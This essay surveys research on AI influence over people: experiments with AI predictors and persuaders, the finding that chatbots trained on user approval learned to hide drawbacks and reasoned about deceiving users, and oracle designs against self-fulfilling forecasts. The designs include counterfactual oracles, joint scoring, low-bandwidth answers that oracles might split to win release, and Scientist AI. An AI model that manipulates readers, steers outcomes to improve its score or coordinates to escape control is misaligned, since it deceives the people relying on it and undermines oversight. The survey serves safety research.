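Taking both boxes pays a dollar more whatever the AI predicted. But someone who thinks the AI predicts choices well may reason that people who take only Box B usually find $3 in it, while people who take both usually find it empty. Philosophers call the first way of reasoning causal and the second evidential, and still disagree about which is right.

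In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel decided what went into the box. In the second study, with 601 people, 45.0% took only Box B with an AI, compared with 15.3% with a random generator. Another group first chatted with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to make them feel understood and predicted, and to finish by saying it knew what they would do next. The chat made no detectable difference, and 42.0% of this group took only Box B. Across both studies, the odds of giving up the guaranteed dollar were 3.39 times as high with an AI.

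No system made real predictions. In the first study, for example, the researchers had the "AI" predict that everybody would take only Box B. Participants in the second study had no information about the "AI" system's accuracy, but on average they expected its prediction to match their choice about 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for the random generator.

In a third study, people made hypothetical decisions. In one scenario, a company has already decided whether to offer a candidate a job, and makes the offer only if its AI predicted that the candidate would not interview elsewhere. The candidate must now accept or decline an interview with another company. Across three such scenarios, people gave up the sure benefit (here, the other interview) in 26.7% of cases when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had, and 10.6% when nobody had, so the effect is not limited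 to AI.

### An arbitrary prediction that becomes more accurate

In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and learned the AI's prediction and the result after each one. The AI always predicted "only Box B" for 100 of them and "both" for the other 101. In the "both" group, the share of people taking only Box B fell to 30.6% by the end, so the prediction was then right for about 69% of them. In the "only Box B" group, choices hardly changed. Across both groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, and note that an observer who looked only at the results might conclude that the AI was good at predicting people.

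Much of the change could have a simpler explanation. People in the second group found Box B empty round after round, and someone who ignored the predictions but noticed the empty box would also start taking both. The researchers left a random generator out of this study because they thought it could not convey a consistent expectation about someone's behaviour without deception. A box that was always empty for a reason unrelated to the predictions would have been a useful comparison.

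The number of people who did not adapt is better evidence that the predictions mattered. In the last round, 30.6% still took only Box B, twice the share who did so with a random generator in the second study. This comparison is also imperfect, because the first group was on its fifth attempt, while the people in the second study were a different group who chose only once.

These experiments also differ from a published forecast because participants never saw the prediction before they chose. In the fourth study, the prediction affected them through the money in the box. This is closer to a lender withdrawing credit from a bank because its model predicts the bank will fail than to depositors reading a forecast and withdrawing their money. So we can't infer the shape of f for any real forecast from these experiments, though they show that people respond to a predictor whose accuracy they know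 nothing about.

The effect meets the test of harm because average earnings would have been higher if everybody had taken both boxes, whatever the AI predicted. Naito and Shirado calculate the loss as 10.7% if the AI always predicts "only Box B" and 42.9% if it always predicts "both".

Whether it bypasses reason is less clear. Naito and Shirado do not regard giving up the dollar as irrational in itself, because evidential reasoning can justify it. But if p is the chance that the AI is right, evidential reasoning favours taking only Box B when

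3p > 1 + 3(1 − p),

which requires p to be above two-thirds. The average estimate of 62% falls short of that, although some individuals may have been more confident. A few people who took only Box B explained that they were trying to do the opposite of what the AI expected. Under these rules, that would have won them nothing if they had succeeded, so they had probably misunderstood the game.

The influence was partly hidden. Participants knew about the prediction, and many mentioned it when explaining their choice, but they did not know that no real predictor had made it. No system chose the prediction for its effects or intended those effects. If anyone manipulated the participants, it was the researchers, who misled them about the predictor. The results are most like those of the oracle whose training drifted to 2%.

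### How persuasive an AI can be when it tries

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared these changes in agreement with those of people who had chatted about something non-political.

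| Persuader | Average shift towards the position (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them, and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

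In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years fundraising for the charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across types of persuader, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

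The researchers got these messages without a long search. They instructed the models to persuade by providing information, and the models did better than humans on all ten issues. Conversations that move people by several points must therefore be common when a model is told to persuade, unlike the one-in-a-million messages that made best-of-1,000 sampling look fairly safe. But an average shift of 13 points on a policy question is no evidence that a model can find words that make a careful reader act against her own judgement, and the researchers did not look for such words.

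The length of an oracle's answer also affects how persuasive it can be. An oracle that reports only a percentage has no room for the many claims a conversation allows, but a single explanation can include some of them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. This suggests that an oracle limited to one explanation would have roughly two-thirds of the effect it would have in conversation. According to Hindustan Times, AI forecasters already explain their reasoning, which helps them persuade decision-makers to take their forecasts seriously.

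In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about politics but much less so about bank runs, since depositors only have to stay frightened long enough to withdraw their money.

### Influence without an aim to persuade

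An AI may be able to change people's minds without being told to persuade them. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports AI conversations with people who believed conspiracy theories. When the researchers removed the AI's persuasive aim but let it give relevant facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points, and they detected no loss of effect. Only removing evidence and reasoned argument made a clear difference.

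Experiments on political opinions are more mixed. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models instructed to argue for one side shifted people's views, but informative conversations had no detectable effect. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that an AI that wasn't trying to push people in either direction still moved their opinions by 0.37 points on a scale from −5 to 5. The more effective of two persuasive versions moved them by 0.96 points. Belief in conspiracy theories may be unusually easy to change through such conversations, because believers often don't know facts that count directly against the theory.

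The result on conspiracy theories means that we can't infer from the size of an effect that an oracle's answer was chosen to produce it. A plain list of a failing bank's bad loans could alarm depositors as much as a message written to alarm them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that standard, the list of bad loans is at most persuasion. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments is harder to classify, because it gave reasons that people could inspect in principle but often couldn't check during a 14-minute conversation.

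AI's persuasiveness does not seem to come from concealment either. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

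The covert chatbot hid what it was doing, so it meets more of the tests for manipulation than the open one, but it had far less influence. One likely reason is that people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot unless they want to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

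This argument is weaker for an oracle. Someone who asks how likely a bank is to survive has already raised the subject, so the oracle doesn't have to wait for an opportunity. The one-point effect is an average over everyone who used the covert chatbot, however often the policy came up, so it doesn't measure how strongly a covert argument affects a person who reads it. Depositors also imitate one another, so a message that alarmed only one in a hundred might matter more to a bank than a one-point shift would in an opinion poll.

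### Training on people's reactions

Most of the persuaders in these experiments were told to persuade, but training can also lead a model to influence people without being told to. Krueger and colleagues found something similar in small learners in 2020, and Williams and colleagues showed this effect in language models in 2024. Besides the chatbots that lied about bookings, they trained a chatbot to advise simulated users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoke for the first time. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead far more often.

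Of the tasks in that work, this one is closest to an oracle in online training, because the chatbot's answer affected what the reader did, which in turn affected the chatbot's reward. However, the researchers acknowledge that it was unrealistic for harmful choices to reliably turn out well for users.

They also found the behaviour difficult to remove or detect. Mixing in safety training did little to reduce it, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Similar harmful behaviour appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. When the researchers rewarded chatbots over conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and made the chatbots little more harmful than training over one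 or two steps did.

When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It sometimes reasoned openly about deceiving users for their own benefit. This might be evidence that the model intended to manipulate users, but they warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. It is much clearer that training selected the replies for their effects, because the researchers built the reward and could see what it favoured.

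Later experiments extended this to other rewards, such as sales in El and Zou and victories in *Evolving Deception*. Together, the experiments are good evidence that optimisation will produce manipulative answers when people's reactions directly determine the reward and manipulation is an easy way to increase it.

Rewarding accuracy creates a different incentive from rewarding approval. A chatbot rewarded for good ratings can benefit from lying about a booking if the user doesn't find out before rating it. A forecaster's score depends on whether the bank survives, so a lie helps only if it makes the outcome easier to predict or brings it closer to the forecast. Scoring for accuracy removes the incentive for many of the lies that approval rewards, but it can still reward announcing 80% for the bank with moderate depositors, or adding a frightening story to a forecast of 2%.

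### Forecasters that could influence the outcome

The language models in these experiments had instructions to persuade or inform people, or their training rewarded them for approval, sales or victories. None received rewards for accurate forecasting. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether a language model chooses a forecast for its influence on an event when the model has information that the forecast will affect the event and that the outcome will determine its score.

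*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) comes fairly close to testing self-fulfilling predictions. Language models trade in a simulated market and also forecast its price now and two, five and ten periods ahead. They receive five extra units of cash for each forecast that comes within 2.5 units of the actual price. Since their orders help set that price, a trader could in principle buy or sell to make its own forecast come true. But the researchers added the forecasts to test whether the traders' expectations were rational and whether they extrapolated from past prices. The traders also differ from an oracle, which places no orders and could move a price only through people who read its answer.

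Park (2026), in *Reflexivity as Prompt*, gave three leading models progressively more information about George Soros's theory that market prices and the conditions they are supposed to reflect influence each other. The models then forecast prices during the dot-com bubble and the global financial crisis. The theory's effect on their accuracy depended on the model and on how much market history it saw. The experiment tests whether a model can use the idea of a self-reinforcing market, but it can't show whether the model's forecasts would move prices, because those prices were already set.

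Another experiment, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (April 2026), put AI agents in prediction markets and told them to maximise their payoff over the current round and all later ones. The agents could post public messages and keep private notes. Their behaviour suggested that they could not plan ahead. They revealed little of what they knew at first, then became more truthful at odd intervals, in rounds 3, 6 and 9. This is only mildly reassuring about oracles, because an oracle does not need to plan over several rounds to choose between predictions of 97% and 2%, and models have improved since the paper appeared.

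The experiments on joint scoring rewarded a predictor for steering a decision, but that predictor was not a language model answering readers' questions.

Evidence from real forecasts is hard to interpret because nobody sees what would have happened without them. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) calls this the central difficulty in studying such feedback. In one of its examples, the market's estimate of the chance that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in June 2024 fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day after an unexpectedly high inflation figure that April. People in financial markets read such estimates and help determine what happens next. But the inflation figure was also a good reason to expect no cut, so the fall alone does not show that the estimate influenced anything.

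Researchers could build a direct test without much difficulty. They could describe the bank with moderate depositors to a model, tell it that f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p and that they will grade its forecast with the Brier score, and see whether it announces 60% or 80%. For the healthy bank, they could run the test that separates drift from choice, by making trusted banks safer and seeing whether the model stops announcing 2%. Simulated depositors would be enough for a first experiment. In a harder version, researchers would withhold f, so the model would have to work out how readers would react. Current AI forecasters may well be able to do that, since AI systems took first and second place among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026.

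## Can an oracle be built whose answers are not chosen for their effects?

In theory, several designs would stop an oracle from choosing answers for their effects. The answers would still have effects, because people consult an oracle so they can act on what it tells them. One older design instead limits how much effect any answer can have.

### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle in 2017. Someone asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives an answer o. A random device then decides what happens to the answer. Usually the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Occasionally there is an "erasure", which means that nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the outcome and scores it. If I is 1 when there is an erasure and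 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o).

The oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, so it can raise its expected reward only by doing well on erased ones. Under a proper scoring rule, its best answer is then the average value of F when the answer is erased. This average does not depend on o, because nobody reads o in those cases. For the purposes of the oracle's reward, f is therefore flat, and the oracle no longer has an incentive to make events more predictable.

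*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) shows why with a diagram that traces a path from a system's decision, through the world, to its reward. The path is never complete. When people read the answer, it affects the world, but the reward is always zero. When the answer is erased, the reward depends on a world that the answer did not affect. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the same design as two parallel worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't, and only the second affects the reward.

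Suppose the healthy bank's depositors are calm, so it has a 97% chance of surviving if nobody reads a forecast. A counterfactual oracle announces 97%, even though announcing 2% would also be accurate and would score slightly better with an ordinary grader.

Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and its self-fulfilling forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts people read did not. By this formula, a perfectly trained network would always forecast about 23% less than the company went on to earn.

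### Forecasts of a world that readers are not in

Heitzig objects that the oracle's answer assumes no one will read it, which anyone reading it knows is false. Since they were always going to read it, the oracle has described a situation other than the one they are in.

The mistake can be harmful. Suppose another bank has just failed, and the healthy bank's depositors are so nervous that it has only a 50% chance of surviving without a forecast. The counterfactual oracle announces 50%, which frightens some depositors into withdrawing their money, and the real chance falls to 30%. The oracle did not choose its answer for this effect, but the answer was 20 points too high and made the bank less safe.

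Readers can correct for their own reaction if they know what it will be. But publishing the correction would change the bank's chances again, so the method works best for readers who keep their calculations private.

People sometimes want a prediction that stops being true once it is announced. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks hope its predictions will be self-negating. One example is the regulator who rescues any bank whose announced chance of survival is below 60%. A counterfactual oracle would announce 40%, the bank's chance if nobody intervenes, and the regulator would then raise it to 95% by rescuing the bank. The regulator needs the 40% figure, but an oracle whose predictions had to stay accurate after publication could not announce it.

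### Rare erasures

Erasures have to be rare for the oracle to be useful, but the oracle learns only from erased answers. If 1% of answers are erased, 10,000 forecasts provide only 100 answers to learn from. Giving a reward of zero whenever people read an answer could also train the system away from good answers. Developers can avoid this by not updating the system when an answer is read. They can also train the oracle on old records first and use erasures to keep it up to date. Unlike old records, the graded questions are a fair sample of everything people ask, because the device picks erasures at random.

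*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are erased only inside the oracle's planning model. Nobody has to go without an answer, but the oracle's forecasts are only as accurate as its model of what people do without one.

Erasures can also be expensive. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, the oracle learns something useful from an erasure only if the doctors then test the treatment without having seen the answer.

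The risk of a harmful answer arising by chance is small, but it would become a concern if erasures were about as rare as harmful messages. An oracle that began with random answers might then produce a harmful one before it had learned anything. Training it on old records first makes this much less likely.

I think two other assumptions are harder to guarantee for a very capable oracle: that the automatic grader is secure against tampering, and that the oracle is myopic.

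An oracle that cared about later questions, or about the success of future copies of itself, could use the answers people read to serve those goals, even though it gets no immediate reward for them. Armstrong and O'Rorke shut the oracle down after each answer so that it has no later rewards to plan for, but this alone does not ensure that training produces a system that cares only about the current question.

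### When other oracles are still talking

Erasing one oracle's answer leaves other oracles' forecasts in place, and those can still affect the outcome. Suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle with a device that independently erases 1% of its answers. When the first oracle's answer is erased, depositors still see the second oracle's forecast 99% of the time. If both oracles have come to give a healthy bank a 2% chance of surviving, the second forecast causes a run, the bank fails, and the first oracle's unread forecast gets a good score. The same happens when the roles are reversed. Each oracle's forecast therefore keeps the other's accurate, even though neither oracle chooses 2% for its effects.

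The newspapers could solve this by sharing one random device, so that both answers are erased together. Armstrong and O'Rorke also warn against responding to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer. Sharing a device is easy for two newspapers but much harder for all the companies that run forecasters to do.

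*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty in getting safe predictions from large language models. If a model is prompted to predict a world in which nobody reads its output, it might infer that something strange has happened there, such as a deceptive AI taking over, because people seldom ignore a powerful predictor. Unread output would be less strange if people had promised in advance to ignore it whenever a random number generator produced a certain number, and the prompt specified that this number had come up. The model might still infer that someone had tampered with the generator.

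Even if that worked, other AI systems might predict what the model would have written, and people might act on their predictions. Hubinger and colleagues are therefore generally pessimistic about asking the model to ignore only its own output, and think it probably has to predict a world without any powerful AI. The more people rely on AI forecasters, the less that world resembles the one they are asking about. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest asking only about the past, which a prediction cannot change. This might be useful for research, but depositors couldn't use it to find out whether their bank will survive next year.

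### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its developers believe are safe. In the extreme case, the list contains just "yes" and "no". Like a limit on message length, this prevents persuasion but not self-fulfilling answers. People read every answer before the oracle receives its reward, so the oracle can still choose among the permitted answers for their effects.

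Suppose the oracle can answer either "survives" or "fails" for the healthy bank, and earns one point for being right. "Survives" earns 0.97 points on average, and "fails" earns 0.98 because it causes a run, so the oracle answers "fails".

Armstrong and O'Rorke recommend asking only questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the same answer would score best whether the oracle spoke or said nothing. The question about the failing bank meets this condition because the bank will almost certainly fail whatever the oracle says, but the question about the healthy bank does not, because "survives" would be the better answer if the oracle kept silent. They write that the worst questions for this design are those where an answer can turn an unlikely outcome into a likely one. But telling these questions apart requires knowing roughly how readers will react, which is often hard.

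Splitting a long answer among several oracles can undo the protection. If developers trust messages of up to five bits but need ten to distinguish 1,024 possibilities, they might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. The combined message could be dangerous even if each half were harmless, and both oracles would benefit if it got them released. Armstrong and O'Rorke propose checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, which requires that the first half can be checked on its own.

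### Two predictors in competition

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* addresses forecasts that help someone choose between options. In one example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For a certain kind of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor that maximises its accuracy announces exactly 70%, because a higher forecast would trigger the extra care and lower the risk to 20%, while a lower one would be further from 90%. As a result, these patients don't get the extra care, which would have saved most of them.

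Asking for one forecast with extra care for the patient and another without it does not solve the problem. The predictor could exaggerate the patient's risk under extra care so that the hospital withholds it, just as the oracle advising the regulator understated the merger's chances. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that someone relying on a single predictor will end up with the option they prefer.

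Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and give each one its own penalty minus the other's. If they forecast a and b for the option the hospital chooses, and the real risk is q, the difference between their expected penalties is

[(a − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(b − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (a − q)² − (b − q)².

The uncertainty term, which rewarded a single predictor for steering the outcome, cancels out. Making the outcome more predictable helps both predictors equally, so neither gains an advantage.

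The hospital also needs a rule for disagreements, and in the main version it believes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option. Suppose one predictor claims a 95% risk with extra care and the other honestly reports 20%. The hospital provides the care, and the liar does worse than its rival by 0.5625. If both claim 95%, they tie, but either could win by switching to the truth. If both exaggerate the benefits of a useless treatment, one can switch to the truth about that treatment without changing the hospital's decision, and then beat the other. Dishonesty that would lead to the wrong choice is therefore never stable. *Joint Scoring Rules* also proves that, among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of competition works, so such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

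The earlier experiment, in which a single predictor learned to steer a decision-maker and became less accurate over all eight actions, also tested this kind of competition. The setup had eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation, and a randomly generated neural network determined the real probabilities. Predictors trained in competition became more accurate over all eight actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving beyond the point where they levelled off with the single predictor.

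Hudson then tried to train steering out of a model that had already learned it. One method stopped rewarding influence, much as training on old records would. Another, which had the model compete with an identical copy of itself, worked about as well. The best method randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different predictions and had them compete. It reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward for influence did. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because they give the more accurate predictor an incentive to get its preferred action chosen. These results come from a toy environment, and the proofs assume that both predictors have the same information.

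The method also needs a decision-maker. A hospital can choose between two treatments, but thousands of depositors cannot jointly choose whether to start a bank run. The options have to be specific too. If someone asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, the predictor can still influence what they order. Long lists of options are manageable, because repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other finds the best of 1,024 options in ten steps.

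If a newspaper instead published the average of two competing forecasts for the healthy bank, neither predictor would gain by making the outcome more predictable. But both could settle on 2% as easily as 97%, and the score would not determine which.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of picking a single number. A fixed rule determines the set in advance. If readers settle on any figure or narrower set within it, the resulting probability must still fall within the original set.

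Listing only 2% and 97% for the healthy bank would not meet this condition. Depositors who saw both figures might withdraw some of their money and leave the bank with, say, a 40% chance, which is not on the list but would fall within a range from 2% to 97%.

Many ranges may meet the condition, including the useless one from 0% to 100%. Heitzig considers two rules for choosing among them. The first picks the smallest range that meets the condition. This range runs from the bank's chance of survival when the oracle gives no answer to the fixed point that repeated corrections would reach from there, provided that the probability of survival rises smoothly with the announcement and readers react to a range no more extremely than they would to the figures in it. The second, even-handed rule picks the smallest range that meets the condition and includes every self-fulfilling figure.

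| Bank | Chance if the oracle gives no answer | Smallest range | Even-handed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy bank, calm depositors | 97% | 97% only | 2% to 97% |
| Healthy bank, nervous depositors | 50% | 2% to 50% | 2% to 97% |
| Bank with moderate depositors | 50% | 50% to 60% | 50% to 60% |

The smallest range is more informative, but it depends heavily on how people feel before anyone asks the oracle. If depositors are nervous, it leaves out the possibility that the bank survives comfortably. The even-handed range includes that possibility but gives a depositor very little information. In Heitzig's startup example, the even-handed range runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and a founder who reads it has about a 41% chance of success, close to the 40% she would have had without an answer.

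People still have to choose the rule, but they do so once, in public and without knowing which bank the next question will be about, so the oracle has no discretion. A more practical difficulty is that the oracle has to estimate how people would react to every range it might publish, but only the range it does publish ever has a result. Heitzig leaves open how a system could learn about the others.

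### Separating the prediction from the decision to publish

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. People would ask it questions as though the answer could have no influence, and a second copy would check whether revealing the answer could do harm. The 2026 version, from researchers at the organisation LawZero and elsewhere, deals with influence more directly.

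Bengio and colleagues now divide the system into a Predictor and a Scaffold. The Predictor estimates how likely an event is if the system publishes a given forecast, which amounts to estimating f. The Scaffold is ordinary, inspectable code that selects the forecast to publish. It searches for a forecast that matches the Predictor's estimate of how likely the event is if that forecast is published. If several match, it selects among them by written, auditable criteria, such as a preference for less predicted harm. If none match, it can select the forecast closest to matching.

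The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data. The ban on rewarding it for the effects of its forecasts rules out reinforcement learning, and also rules out choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by comparing how well their published forecasts turned out. Results that appear after publication can go into the data for a later Predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

For the healthy bank, the Predictor would report that either 97% or 2% would come true if published, and the Scaffold would publish 97% because that answer is expected to cause less harm. This design moves the choice from the Predictor to a rule that people wrote, which still selects the answer for its effects. Heitzig offers the set-valued approach as a rule for the Scaffold that would avoid selecting answers this way, though the Scaffold would then have to publish a range.

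The Scaffold can also refuse to publish a forecast if the Predictor estimates that publishing it would do too much harm. But depositors might learn to read a refusal as a warning. If the oracle usually publishes figures for sound banks, its silence about one bank could start the run that the refusal was meant to prevent.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. It has the form

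probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with any given level of training error, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because they consider harms that would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. A forecast of 2% for the healthy bank requires no error at all. The argument therefore offers little protection against a harmful self-fulfilling forecast, and the Scaffold's criteria have to provide it. *AI Safety* (2026) similarly treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

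### Influence without a chosen answer

Suppose an oracle follows the even-handed rule and reports that the healthy bank's chance of survival is between 2% and 97%, depending on how depositors respond. Some are alarmed and withdraw their money, others see the queue and do the same, and the bank fails. The report influenced them and did as much harm as a forecast of 2% would have. But neither the oracle nor its training selected the report because it would cause a run, and the rule would have produced the same range if the run had been harder to predict. The oracle also told depositors that the outcome depended on them, unlike the oracle that announced 2% to improve its score.

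The Scaffold that publishes 97%, by contrast, picks that answer because it keeps the bank open. Whether it hides anything from the depositors depends on whether they know about its criteria for choosing answers. If the company that runs it has published the criteria, depositors can find out that 2% would also have been accurate and why the Scaffold did not publish it. If the company has kept the criteria secret, the depositors are in much the same position as those whose oracle announced 97% because it scored better, except that here people intended the effect.

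How much an oracle's answers affect people therefore depends on f, not on how the oracle picks them. If a government insured every deposit, f would be nearly flat, and even an oracle that chose its forecasts for their effects could barely change the outcome.
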